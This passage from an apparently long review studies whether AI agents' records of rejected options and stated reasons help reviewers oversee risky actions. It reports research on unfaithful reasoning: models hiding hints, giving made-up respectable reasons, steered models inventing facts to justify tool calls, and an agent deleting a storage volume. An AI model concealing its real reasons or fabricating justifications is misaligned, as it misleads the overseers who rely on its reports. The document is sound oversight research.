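| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

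The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and left most of the successful ones alone. They did much better than the human testers did with dangerous commands, though the tasks are too different to compare properly. However, their interventions rescued fewer than half of the failing runs, so noticing a problem was apparently easier than finding an action that would fix it.

A list of rejected options may help an AI reviewer most here, since each option is a possible replacement. But it would help only if the agent had considered and rejected the right action. In many of the simulated failures, the agent had overlooked a document or an image, and an agent that doesn't know about a document is unlikely to list reading it as an option. Canale and Soulis didn't give their supervisors such lists, so this is a guess.

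They also found that a model can be better at explaining a failure than at preventing it. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the complete run and was told that it had failed, its corrections had an average effect of 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same 62 runs live. As a live supervisor, it often intervened early and made the agent read another document or order, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the point it identified as decisive when it saw the whole run. The other three models that did both jobs showed no clear gap, so this may be peculiar to one model. It is still a reason to test reviewers on pending actions rather than on how well they explain past failures.

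All of these failures were honest mistakes by small models, and Canale and Soulis chose tasks on which the agent failed repeatedly. An agent trying to mislead its supervisor would presumably be harder to stop. Sending only the doubtful cases to a person requires a reviewing model whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. On the deception transcripts used by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct judgements from its mistakes.

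If a model does the review, someone also has to check the model's work. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system. Auditing a sample of the written records might make that easier, but the auditors would be reading the same persuasive text.

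### The missing comparison

None of these experiments had reviewers judge the same agent actions with and without a record of rejected alternatives. Xu and colleagues compared showing two suggested answers with showing none. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed several interface features at once, but showing rejected options was not one of the changes. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* and the supervisors in *ReplayRCA* worked without such records. The arguments for and against showing reviewers the rejected options therefore both rest on analogy.

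A direct trial would not be hard to design. Researchers would collect a set of proposed actions, some of them harmful, and assign reviewers at random to one of three displays:

- the action and its context
- the same, plus the agent's reason for choosing it
- the same again, plus the rejected options and the reasons against them

Without the middle group, a benefit that came from one informative sentence about the chosen action could be mistaken for a benefit of comparing alternatives. The agent itself should write the records, and bad ones that leave out the best option should be kept, because reviewers would have to deal with those in practice.

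The researchers would need to count both the harmful and the harmless actions each group refused, because a reviewer could catch every error by refusing everything. They should also record how long each decision took and run sessions of well over 50 prompts, because the human testers did worst in sessions of that length.

The trial would have to be much larger than most of the studies above. If reviewers caught 14% of harmful actions without seeing the rejected options and 20% after seeing them, a standard rule of thumb gives a little over 600 harmful actions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would need more if each reviewer judged many actions, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

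A company that already runs agents could collect this evidence during normal work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the people overseeing it still notice them. If the company attached full records, including the rejected options, to a random half of the planted actions, it would learn whether those options made any difference. The harness would have to block every planted action even after approval, since reviewers would probably approve most of them.

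## Do the stated reasons match how the model chose?

The hypothetical agent that recommended deleting volume 17 wrote that a setup script would load fresh test data. A reviewer can confirm that by reading the script, but the record could still misrepresent how the agent chose in three ways. It could omit the reason that mattered, such as a note in some file marking the volume obsolete. It could include a reason that did not matter, if the agent would have deleted the volume with or without the script. Or it could list an option the agent never weighed, because the format required alternatives and "work on a copy" was easy to add.

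One record can be false in all three ways, but each takes a different experiment to detect. Researchers find omitted reasons by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. They find irrelevant reasons by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. To detect an option that the model never weighed, they would have to track the model's preferences as it reasons, and only one of the studies below comes close. Nearly all of this research uses quiz questions or simple choices. It examines reasoning traces or explanations that a model gives afterwards, not records that an agent writes before a consequential action.

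### Hints and planted mistakes

Work on omitted reasons began with Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affected its answers. They cut the reasoning short, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue, and then asked for the answer. In one algebra problem, the model had to work out 24% of 30%. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and picked a different option. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one,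 but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, where the model would mostly have given the same answer without it.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports a similar split for an agent based on GPT-4o. Contradicting the agent's first reasoning step left its answer essentially unchanged on 96% of science questions but only 20% of math questions. These results come from just 30 traces, and an agent that ignores a planted falsehood may have noticed that it is false.

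In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also tested hints, this time on reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. They inserted hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't assume that a long trace is complete.

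Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models, using the same six types of hint, including a professor's opinion, the model's own earlier answer and a leaked answer key. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's 39% in 2025 and its successor's 89.9% is much larger, so some newer models probably do mention hints more often. Models were least likely to acknowledge the hint when they had followed their own earlier answer, doing so in only 35.5% of those cases. This is relevant to agents on long tasks, which have many earlier statements of their own to follow.

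A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares models' traces with their visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

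An alternatives record is visible text that an agent writes for somebody else, so it may resemble the visible answers more than the traces. The comparison relies on keywords such as "source" and "expert", which can appear even when the model doesn't admit any influence. Visible answers are also usually much shorter than traces, so they have less room for reasons. Even so, an auditor who receives only the record could miss an influence that the agent openly admits in the trace. A company that keeps both the record and the trace can compare them.

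### Influences that arrive through tools

Most hint experiments put the hint in the user's message, but an agent learns much of what it knows from files, emails and error messages that its tools return. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, tested whether this difference matters. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The model receives evidence of the user's political leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result, and then writes an answer. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model took no firm position without that evidence.

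When an answer matched the user's leanings, they checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the model to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but sometimes only because the model became less open about what was in the user's message. Telling the model that somebody would monitor its reasoning did not reliably help either.

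The models were giving opinions, not deleting anything, and the exact rates depended on which AI judge read the traces. But the finding gives some reason to doubt that agents' records would include what influenced their choices. The PocketOS agent found its key in a file, and these models were least likely to acknowledge influences that came from files.

### Reasons that a model makes up

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for omitted and invented reasons together. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave him out. With the inserted sentence, Qwen3-235B included the expected name only 8% of the time when the reason was hatred of humans, and 7% when it was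 milder, such as pseudoscientists using Einstein's name.

The researchers asked the models why the name was missing. Qwen3-235B gave the planted reason in 71% of cases when that reason was mild and 18% when it was hateful. The smaller Qwen3-8B gave it in 14% of mild cases and 1% of hateful ones. When they left it out, the models typically offered respectable explanations unrelated to the planted sentence, such as aiming for a diversity of fields.

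Crane also asked his agent for a reason after the fact. An alternatives record is at least written before the outcome, but the agent may already have made its choice when it starts writing. These results suggest that if the real reason looks bad, the agent may give a better-looking one instead.

### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, April 2026) looked inside two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, while they decided whether to call a tool. The main test, When2Call, gives a model a request and a set of tools. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't do the job. The researchers also used tool-calling problems from the BFCL benchmark.

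As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from those numbers. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

The *x* values are the activations. The researchers fit the weights, *w*, on cases where they know whether the model called a tool, then test the formula on other cases. If *p* is at least 0.5, the probe predicts a tool call. The formula is too simple to do much computation, so when it predicts well, the activations probably contain the information in a fairly direct form.

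Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the probe just before the model wrote the first word of its reasoning. They scored it by how often it ranked a random case that ended in a tool call above a random one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was above 0.9 for both models on both sets of problems. It dipped early in the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final one more than 80% of the time.

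A successful prediction does not show that the early activations cause the choice. To test that, the researchers averaged the activations from cases that ended in a tool call, subtracted the average from the other cases, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it ran. This is called steering. Adding the difference pushes the model towards a tool call, and subtracting it pushes the model away. They report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the problems. The strongest push had these effects, each measured on 100 cases:

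| Model and problems | Calls that steering prevented | Calls that steering caused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Pushing in an unrelated direction of similar size flipped none, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

The text often changed to fit the new choice. For example, one user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it couldn't play music and told the user so. With steering, it first reasoned the same way, but then decided that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two AI judges compared the steered and unsteered responses. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the responses in which steering had caused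 a tool call. In 53 of those, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds.

If an agent with this tendency had to write an alternatives record, it could presumably argue for either choice, so a reviewer would learn little from how well the argument reads. But the experiment doesn't show that an early leaning is final, because the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning. In the unsteered runs, the early and final predictions differed in up to a fifth of cases, and in some of these the model may have switched choices as it reasoned.

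### Evidence that the choice comes later

A probe also reveals less when the choice is easy to predict from the request. If somebody asks for a song and no tool plays music, a person could predict the outcome without any access to the model. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, August 2026) controlled for this by comparing its probe with a predictor that saw only the text.

Their model, Qwen3-8B, read synthetic group conversations and decided at each point whether to speak up or stay silent, which makes this one of the few studies to include a no-action option. Before the reasoning began, the probe scored 0.664 and the text-only predictor 0.631, so the activations added little information about the decision beyond what was in the text. The probe's score stayed low through most of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end. In a version of the model that the researchers trained to decide without reasoning,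 the probe scored 0.997 immediately after the prompt.

Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning off halfway and compared the results with runs in which meaningless filler of the same length replaced it. Keeping the first half of the reasoning moved decisions closer to the ones the model made with its full reasoning. The effect was modest but reliable, so the written reasoning had some influence on the model's decisions.

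If a harness prompts an agent like this for alternatives early, the agent will not yet have settled on a choice. An agent trained to act directly could write an identical record after it had already chosen, and a reviewer could not tell the two apart. Mendi and Bent ran their full set of probe tests on only one model, but other research suggests that task difficulty explains part of their disagreement with Esakkiraja and colleagues.

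In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested small models on yes-or-no questions. They could predict a model's answer before it reasoned, usually with a score above 0.9. The scores fell to between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They could read the final answer very early on easy questions that mostly tested recall, but hard science questions seemed to require genuine reasoning.

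So an agent is most likely to have already made its choice before it writes the record when the case looks easy to it, whether or not it is. The PocketOS agent seems to have treated the deletion as a routine repair. A record would have been especially useful there, but these results suggest that the agent might have written it only after deciding to delete.

### A probe can read the next word instead

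Han, Kim and Jeon raised a more basic problem with probes in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026). A model that compares several options has to write their names, and just before it writes one, its activations must contain the information it needs to produce that name. A probe might detect this information, and a researcher could mistake it for a decision.

The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. They used one probe on those activations to predict the candidate the model was about to name, and another to predict its final answer. The first probe was right 97% of the time. The second was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. In an exploratory test, the researchers replaced the activations at such a point with those from just before a different candidate's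 name. The model then named that other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer hardly ever changed.

An alternatives record names one option after another, so probe readings taken while an agent writes one can be hard to interpret. A strong reading for "delete the volume" might mean only that the agent is about to write those words, not that it has chosen that option. Han and colleagues recommend testing for both the next option and the final choice at the same position.

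Their criticism applies less to the early readings by Esakkiraja and colleagues, who probed before the reasoning began, typically hundreds of words before any tool call. Steering also changed what their models finally did, whereas swapping the next name did not. The criticism applies more to the high scores at the end of the reasoning, both in that study and in *Why2Speak*, because the decision is then the next thing the model will write.

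Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions. Even before the model had mentioned any option, a probe could detect its final answer much more easily than the next option. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they can't say which of these made the difference.

### Knowing a fact and acting against it

An agent could also record a fact correctly but not act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b move through a small text-based maze, where it needed to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the agent walked into a wall, even though the model, when asked separately about the same position, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

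The researchers chose these three cases because the agent had failed, so the cases can't show how common this is. A separate question may also bring out knowledge that the model did not use when it acted. Still, the cases are a reason not to rely on an agent to follow its own reversal condition. If the agent recorded that it would not delete a volume used by production, and a lookup shows that production uses the volume, the harness should block the deletion.

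Okcu and colleagues also tracked how each choice developed, which provides the closest evidence on whether a model weighs more than one option. They interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made the model pick a direction immediately. Over 1,276 decisions, its pick changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Any option the model picked along the way was presumably a real candidate. But the method can't prove that an option was never considered seriously, because the model may have given some weight to options it never picked.

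The changes of favourite rarely had an obvious factual cause. Of 682 changes, only 14 coincided with a change in whether the model correctly answered questions about nearby walls, the key or the door. An agent that writes "I switched to working on a copy because I found that production uses the volume" is giving a clearer factual reason than most of the changes in this maze appeared to have.

The reasoning text still strongly affected the model's choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the second-favourite direction was correct, that direction became the favourite every time if the model had been less than 70% sure of its choice, and in 62.5% of cases if the model had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed the favourite in about 10% of cases. A comparison of options could therefore affect the choice if the agent writes it early enough. *Beyond the Commitment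 Boundary* (2026) puts the limit at the point where the model commits to an answer. When the same model worked on mathematics problems, the steps before that point were meaningful, but later ones seemed to have no influence on the answer.

### What an early choice does to a record

If an agent has settled on deleting a volume before it writes the record, listing alternatives did not help it choose, so one of the benefits supporters hope for is lost. The stated reasons may still be true, because, as Lanham and colleagues point out, reasoning written after a decision can be faithful. For example, an agent that has just read the setup script might lean towards deletion at once because the script reloads the data. Its record would then give the real reason, even though a probe would show that the choice came first. An agent can also stay undecided until the last line of its reasoning and still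 leave out the note that swayed it.

If the model chooses early, the record is thus a justification. An investigator can test it by removing the script, running the agent again and seeing whether it still deletes the volume. This test doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it is available to a company that uses a closed model through its provider's interface and usually gets only text.

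The steering experiments show why checking the facts is not enough. A reviewer could catch the steered answer about "Baby Shark" by reading the description of the volume tool. But when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered answer was harder to catch. Qwen3-4B normally called the search tool immediately. When the researchers steered it away from tool calls, it reasoned about whether the tool also needed the state, and finally asked the user for more details. That looks like ordinary caution, so a reviewer would have little reason to suspect that something other than the stated concern had stopped the search.

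## How can a record be checked against the model's behaviour?

A reviewer who can't tell from a record's wording whether its reasons are genuine can run a counterfactual test by changing one fact and running the agent again. Such tests rest on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*). Most measurements so far come from classification questions and chatbot answers, so they apply to alternatives records only by analogy.

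### Measuring what an explanation adds

In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, a model reads a case, such as a description of a patient, gives one of two answers and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then predicts how the first model will answer another case that differs in one or two details. It does this once with only the first answer and once with the explanation as well. The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

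A gain of ten points is more impressive when only fifteen points were left to gain, so the researchers divide by the room for improvement. They call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them, so the NSG is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250), or about 35%. An NSG of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, 0% that the explanations did not change accuracy, and a negative value that they lowered it.

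The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on topics such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas on the road. They took the changed cases from real data, so a patient never had an impossible mix of symptoms. Every model's explanations helped on average across five predictors, with an NSG between 11% and 37%.

In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, though, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car drive on and explained that, with the numbers equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. A reviewer would have found this explanation reasonable, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, the model swerved into the men.

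The averages also hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 43% on the diabetes cases and only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations scored −30%. When Hao and colleagues planted hateful reasons, models concealed them. In the income data, however, changes in sex or race were no more likely than other changes to expose a misleading explanation. The explanations did worst on education and occupation, so rather than concealing embarrassing reasons, models may in some cases simply be poor at describing how they weigh factors.

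Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by less for the other families. The models' own explanations consistently scored higher, but the replacements achieved most of the same NSG. A high NSG is therefore mainly evidence that an explanation is sensible, and only weak evidence that the model has reported on itself.

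### Predictors that don't need the explanation

How much an explanation helps also depends on the predictor using it. With explanations, the weakest of the five predictors improved from 65% to 77%, and the strongest from 79% to 84%. In cases where the answer stayed the same, predictors without explanations wrongly expected it to change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations roughly halved this error for most of them. So part of the gain came from learning that a detail did not matter, which is useful but easier than identifying the detail that would reverse a choice.

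Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and AI judges to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Both were more accurate when they saw the model's explanations. The weaker AI judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15.

Studies disagree about which kind of text is most useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that for the Qwen models, short explanations written for users, averaging about 135 words, were more useful than reasoning traces of about 722 words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found the opposite on reading-comprehension questions. Brief justifications written after the answer raised exact-match accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. But one model's reasoning also helped greatly in predicting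 other models' answers, so much of the benefit probably came from facts about the passage. An alternatives record resembles the brief justification, unless the agent also writes down the facts it relied on.

An AI predictor may barely use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI predictors guess how a text classifier would label new examples, half of which the classifier got wrong. On several datasets, predictors that knew only the task and the possible labels scored above 70%. They could do this largely by solving the task themselves, since they would often make the same mistakes as the classifier. The predictors did equally well whether the explanation of how the classifier recognised dentists' biographies listed words such as "teeth" or academic words such as "Professor".

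The same problem would arise with the storage volume. Even without the record, any sensible reader would predict that an agent won't delete the volume if told that production uses it, so a correct prediction there isn't evidence for the record. A useful test has to include changes where the record and common sense support different predictions. For classifiers, Poché and colleagues similarly recommend testing more of the cases where the classifier was wrong.

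### Explaining unusual behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) reported a much less encouraging result. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), first runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour, makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and measures how each edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A separate AI judge then checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

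In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing a random-number function. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma misstated the range of its output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Nothing else had changed, so the names had apparently caused the mistake.

The researchers used these experiments to test models' own explanations. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and judged whether an edit would change the behaviour. Adding an explanation from the model that had produced the behaviour did not improve their predictions, whether that model was Qwen3-8B or the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers then trained both models on explanations from past investigations. The trained models' explanations improved the weaker predictors'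 judgements but made the stronger predictors' judgements worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

Looking inside the model didn't help either. The researchers gave the predictor three tools that read a model's activations:

- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about them
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words
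- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into labelled features

On the same scale as the probe scores, where 0.5 is guessing, Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from Gemma's transcripts alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 when it also had one of the tools. The tools didn't improve GPT-5.5's or Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions either, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. For example, when a user asked what goals Twitch streamers set, Gemma called a tool for a channel named "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude that the default setting was irrelevant.

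### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model doesn't seem to be the main reason the results differ. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and one found an NSG of 29% while the other found no gain, although Karvonen and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning mode.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues gave models a short list of facts and two possible answers, so an explanation only had to identify the facts that mattered most. In CHIVE, almost any word in a long prompt could be responsible. The investigators had also selected behaviour that looked strange, and models often can't identify the cause of their strange mistakes. If Gemma had been able to identify the names "max" and "min" as misleading, it might not have made the error.

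The baselines also differed. In the first study, a predictor without the explanation received a bare answer such as "yes, heart disease". In CHIVE, it received the model's full response, which can already contain much of what an explanation would add.

In another CHIVE case, the hidden cause was something as ordinary as list order. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses. List order could also influence an agent that lists four options and recommends the first, and shuffling the options would reveal this.

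An alternatives record falls between these two settings. The agent has a few options and some stated facts, much as in the medical cases, but a company most wants explanations for the agent's strange actions. So a record may well predict routine choices better than the mistakes that matter most.

The reversal condition is probably the weakest part of the record. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), an earlier paper led by Mayne, asked models to change a case so that their own answer would flip. The models proposed either a change so large that it was bound to work, which was uninformative, or a smaller one that could be misleading. Telling them to predict their own answer first did not significantly help. An agent could write that it would keep a volume "if the whole company depended on it". That is surely true, but the reader still wouldn't know what the agent would do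 if one colleague had files there.

### The reconstruction test

Lumbroso proposes a two-part reconstruction test that checks the reversal condition along with the rest of the record. In the first part, a person or model that was not involved in the decision receives only the record and a description of one changed fact. This reader predicts whether the choice will stay the same and points to the words in the record that support the prediction.

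In the second part, a tester runs the model that wrote the record twice, once on the original brief (the task and context it was given) and once on the brief with the changed fact. Both runs must use the same model version and settings as the original. The tester leaves the old record out of both runs because the models that Young tested often followed their own earlier answers without mentioning it. The tester then compares the result with the reader's prediction.

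| | The agent changes its choice | The agent keeps its choice |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader predicted a change** | The stated condition seems to matter. | The condition may be decorative, or the agent may have been right to ignore it. |
| **The reader predicted no change** | An unstated reason may have mattered, or the rerun lacked context, or the agent is inconsistent. | The record and the behaviour agree. |

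Lumbroso thinks the bottom-left result deserves the most attention because it could reveal a reason that the record omits. He treats any mismatch as grounds for investigation rather than proof of a fault. Even a record that predicts an agent's choice perfectly can rest on a false belief about the world.

He illustrates the first part with his record about logins for a mobile app. If the security review named in its reversal condition happens, the record predicts a switch to sessions stored on the server. If the team adds a web version of the app, no stated condition applies, but a reader can work out from the rationale that the choice is open again. If the app's colours change, the choice should stay the same. The colour change is a control, and an agent that switches anyway is either inconsistent or sensitive to something irrelevant.

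Some details of the scoring prevent easy passes. The reader has to predict which option the agent will choose, not just that its choice will change. If the agent doesn't repeat its original choice on the unchanged brief, the tester reports that separately. If the record supports no prediction, the tester counts it as undetermined, not as a prediction of no change. Otherwise vague records would score well, because most changes to the brief don't affect the agent's choice.

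Lumbroso had not run the test on any case when he published it, though he says more than a thousand suitable records exist across about seventy projects. No one had published a use of the test by early December 2026.

### Testing the storage-volume record

For example, in the better record for volume 17, the agent preferred deleting the volume to copying it because deletion was quicker and a setup script would load fresh data. This preference held only if nothing other than the staging tests used the volume. Suppose the agent had also read a note in the project's files calling the volume obsolete, but left this out of the record.

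A tester writes five changed versions of the brief, then runs the agent 20 times on each version and 20 times on the original. The harness simulates every action, so nothing is really deleted. All the numbers below are invented.

| Brief | Prediction from the record | Delete | New credentials | Copy | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Delete | 17 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Production also uses the volume | Copy | 2 | 0 | 15 | 3 |
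| The setup script loads no data | Copy | 15 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| No note calls the volume obsolete | Delete | 5 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| The volume has a different number | Delete | 16 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New credentials arrive within a minute | New credentials | 6 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

With 20 runs, a difference of one or two runs is meaningless. CHIVE uses a reasonable standard. It counts an edit as having an effect if the frequency of a behaviour changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the frequency changes by at most 15.

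On the original brief, the agent deleted the volume in 85% of runs. This fell to 10% when production used the volume, which supports the reversal condition. It fell only to 75% without the setup script's data, which suggests that the script sounded like a good reason but had little influence on the decision, although the agent may have assumed that the data would come from somewhere else. Removing the note cut deletions to 25%, so the note evidently had a large influence, yet it does not appear in the record. Using a different number had no effect, as should be the case.

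These results can also give a simulatability score (NSG). The record predicts the most common choice in three of the five changed briefs. Suppose readers who know only the brief and the original choice get two right, the production brief and the one with the different number. The NSG is then (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 33%. Five briefs are far too few for a reliable figure, but a company could pool results across many records. The production brief is the one that tests the agent's stated condition, but it adds nothing to the score because readers get it right with or without the record.

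The result also depends on where the tester puts the changed fact. In this example, all the changes are in the brief, where the agent can't miss them. If the only sign that production used the volume were in a list of services, the agent might still delete the volume in 18 of 20 runs because it never opened the list. The reversal condition would still be sincere, because the agent would act on the fact if it knew. A company should therefore run both versions. The first tests whether the agent responds to the fact, and the second tests whether it looks for it, which the PocketOS agent, by its own later account, failed to do.

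The obsolete note also shows how much the test depends on what the tester chooses to change. Nothing in the record suggests that the note mattered, so the tester has to go through what the agent read and try removing the note. A tester who changed only the facts listed in the record would have missed the most important influence.

### Options that the agent never chooses

In the first five rows of the table, the agent never asked for new credentials. It had rejected that option because the platform team would not be available until morning. In the last row, where the team could respond within a minute, the agent asked in 11 of 20 runs, which suggests that asking was not a straw option.

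To test for a straw option, the tester has to remove the stated objection and make the option clearly attractive, because even a real candidate will lose every time if it is worse in every situation tried. If the agent still never chooses it, the tester has reason to suspect a straw option, but there are innocent explanations. The agent may have another objection that it left out, in which case the record is incomplete but the option may still be real. The result may also be due to chance, since an agent that would choose an option 10% of the time will fail to choose it in 20 runs about one time in eight.

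The 11 runs show that the agent can choose new credentials, but not that it considered them before it wrote the original record.

### What can go wrong with a rerun

An agent may give different answers to the same brief. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed repeated runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. Across 11 combinations of model and task, the share of cases in which every run ended in the same decision ranged from 64% to 100%. This measure depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. Comparing one run before a change with one run after it therefore shows very little.

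Randomness also limits how well any explanation can score. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor, one that always chose the model's most likely answer, would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B. The actual figure was 36%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Comparing only an agent's final decisions across runs can miss differences in its actions. In one of Khatchadourian's cases, about a negative trade price, an agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs, but in one run it also called the tool that escalates a case to a person.

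Some situations can't be replayed. A colleague who has already answered the agent's question won't answer it afresh 20 times, and the files may have changed since. *DNative-Twin* (2026) proposes running the agent in an isolated copy of the system as it was when the agent made the decision, with simulated versions of any tool that could affect the real world. But an agent given a changed brief may ask a question it didn't ask the first time, and the stored tool responses won't contain the answer. Few companies seem to keep the data needed to build such a copy. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) checked a small set of agent traces for the information required to replay a decision under changed conditions, and none contained all of it.

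The model may also have changed. A company that uses a model through a provider's interface can't rerun an old version once the provider withdraws it, and a newer version's choices are weak evidence of why the old one acted. Saved settings can also be wrong. Some of Khatchadourian's logs recorded the randomness setting as zero when the software had never sent that setting to the provider.

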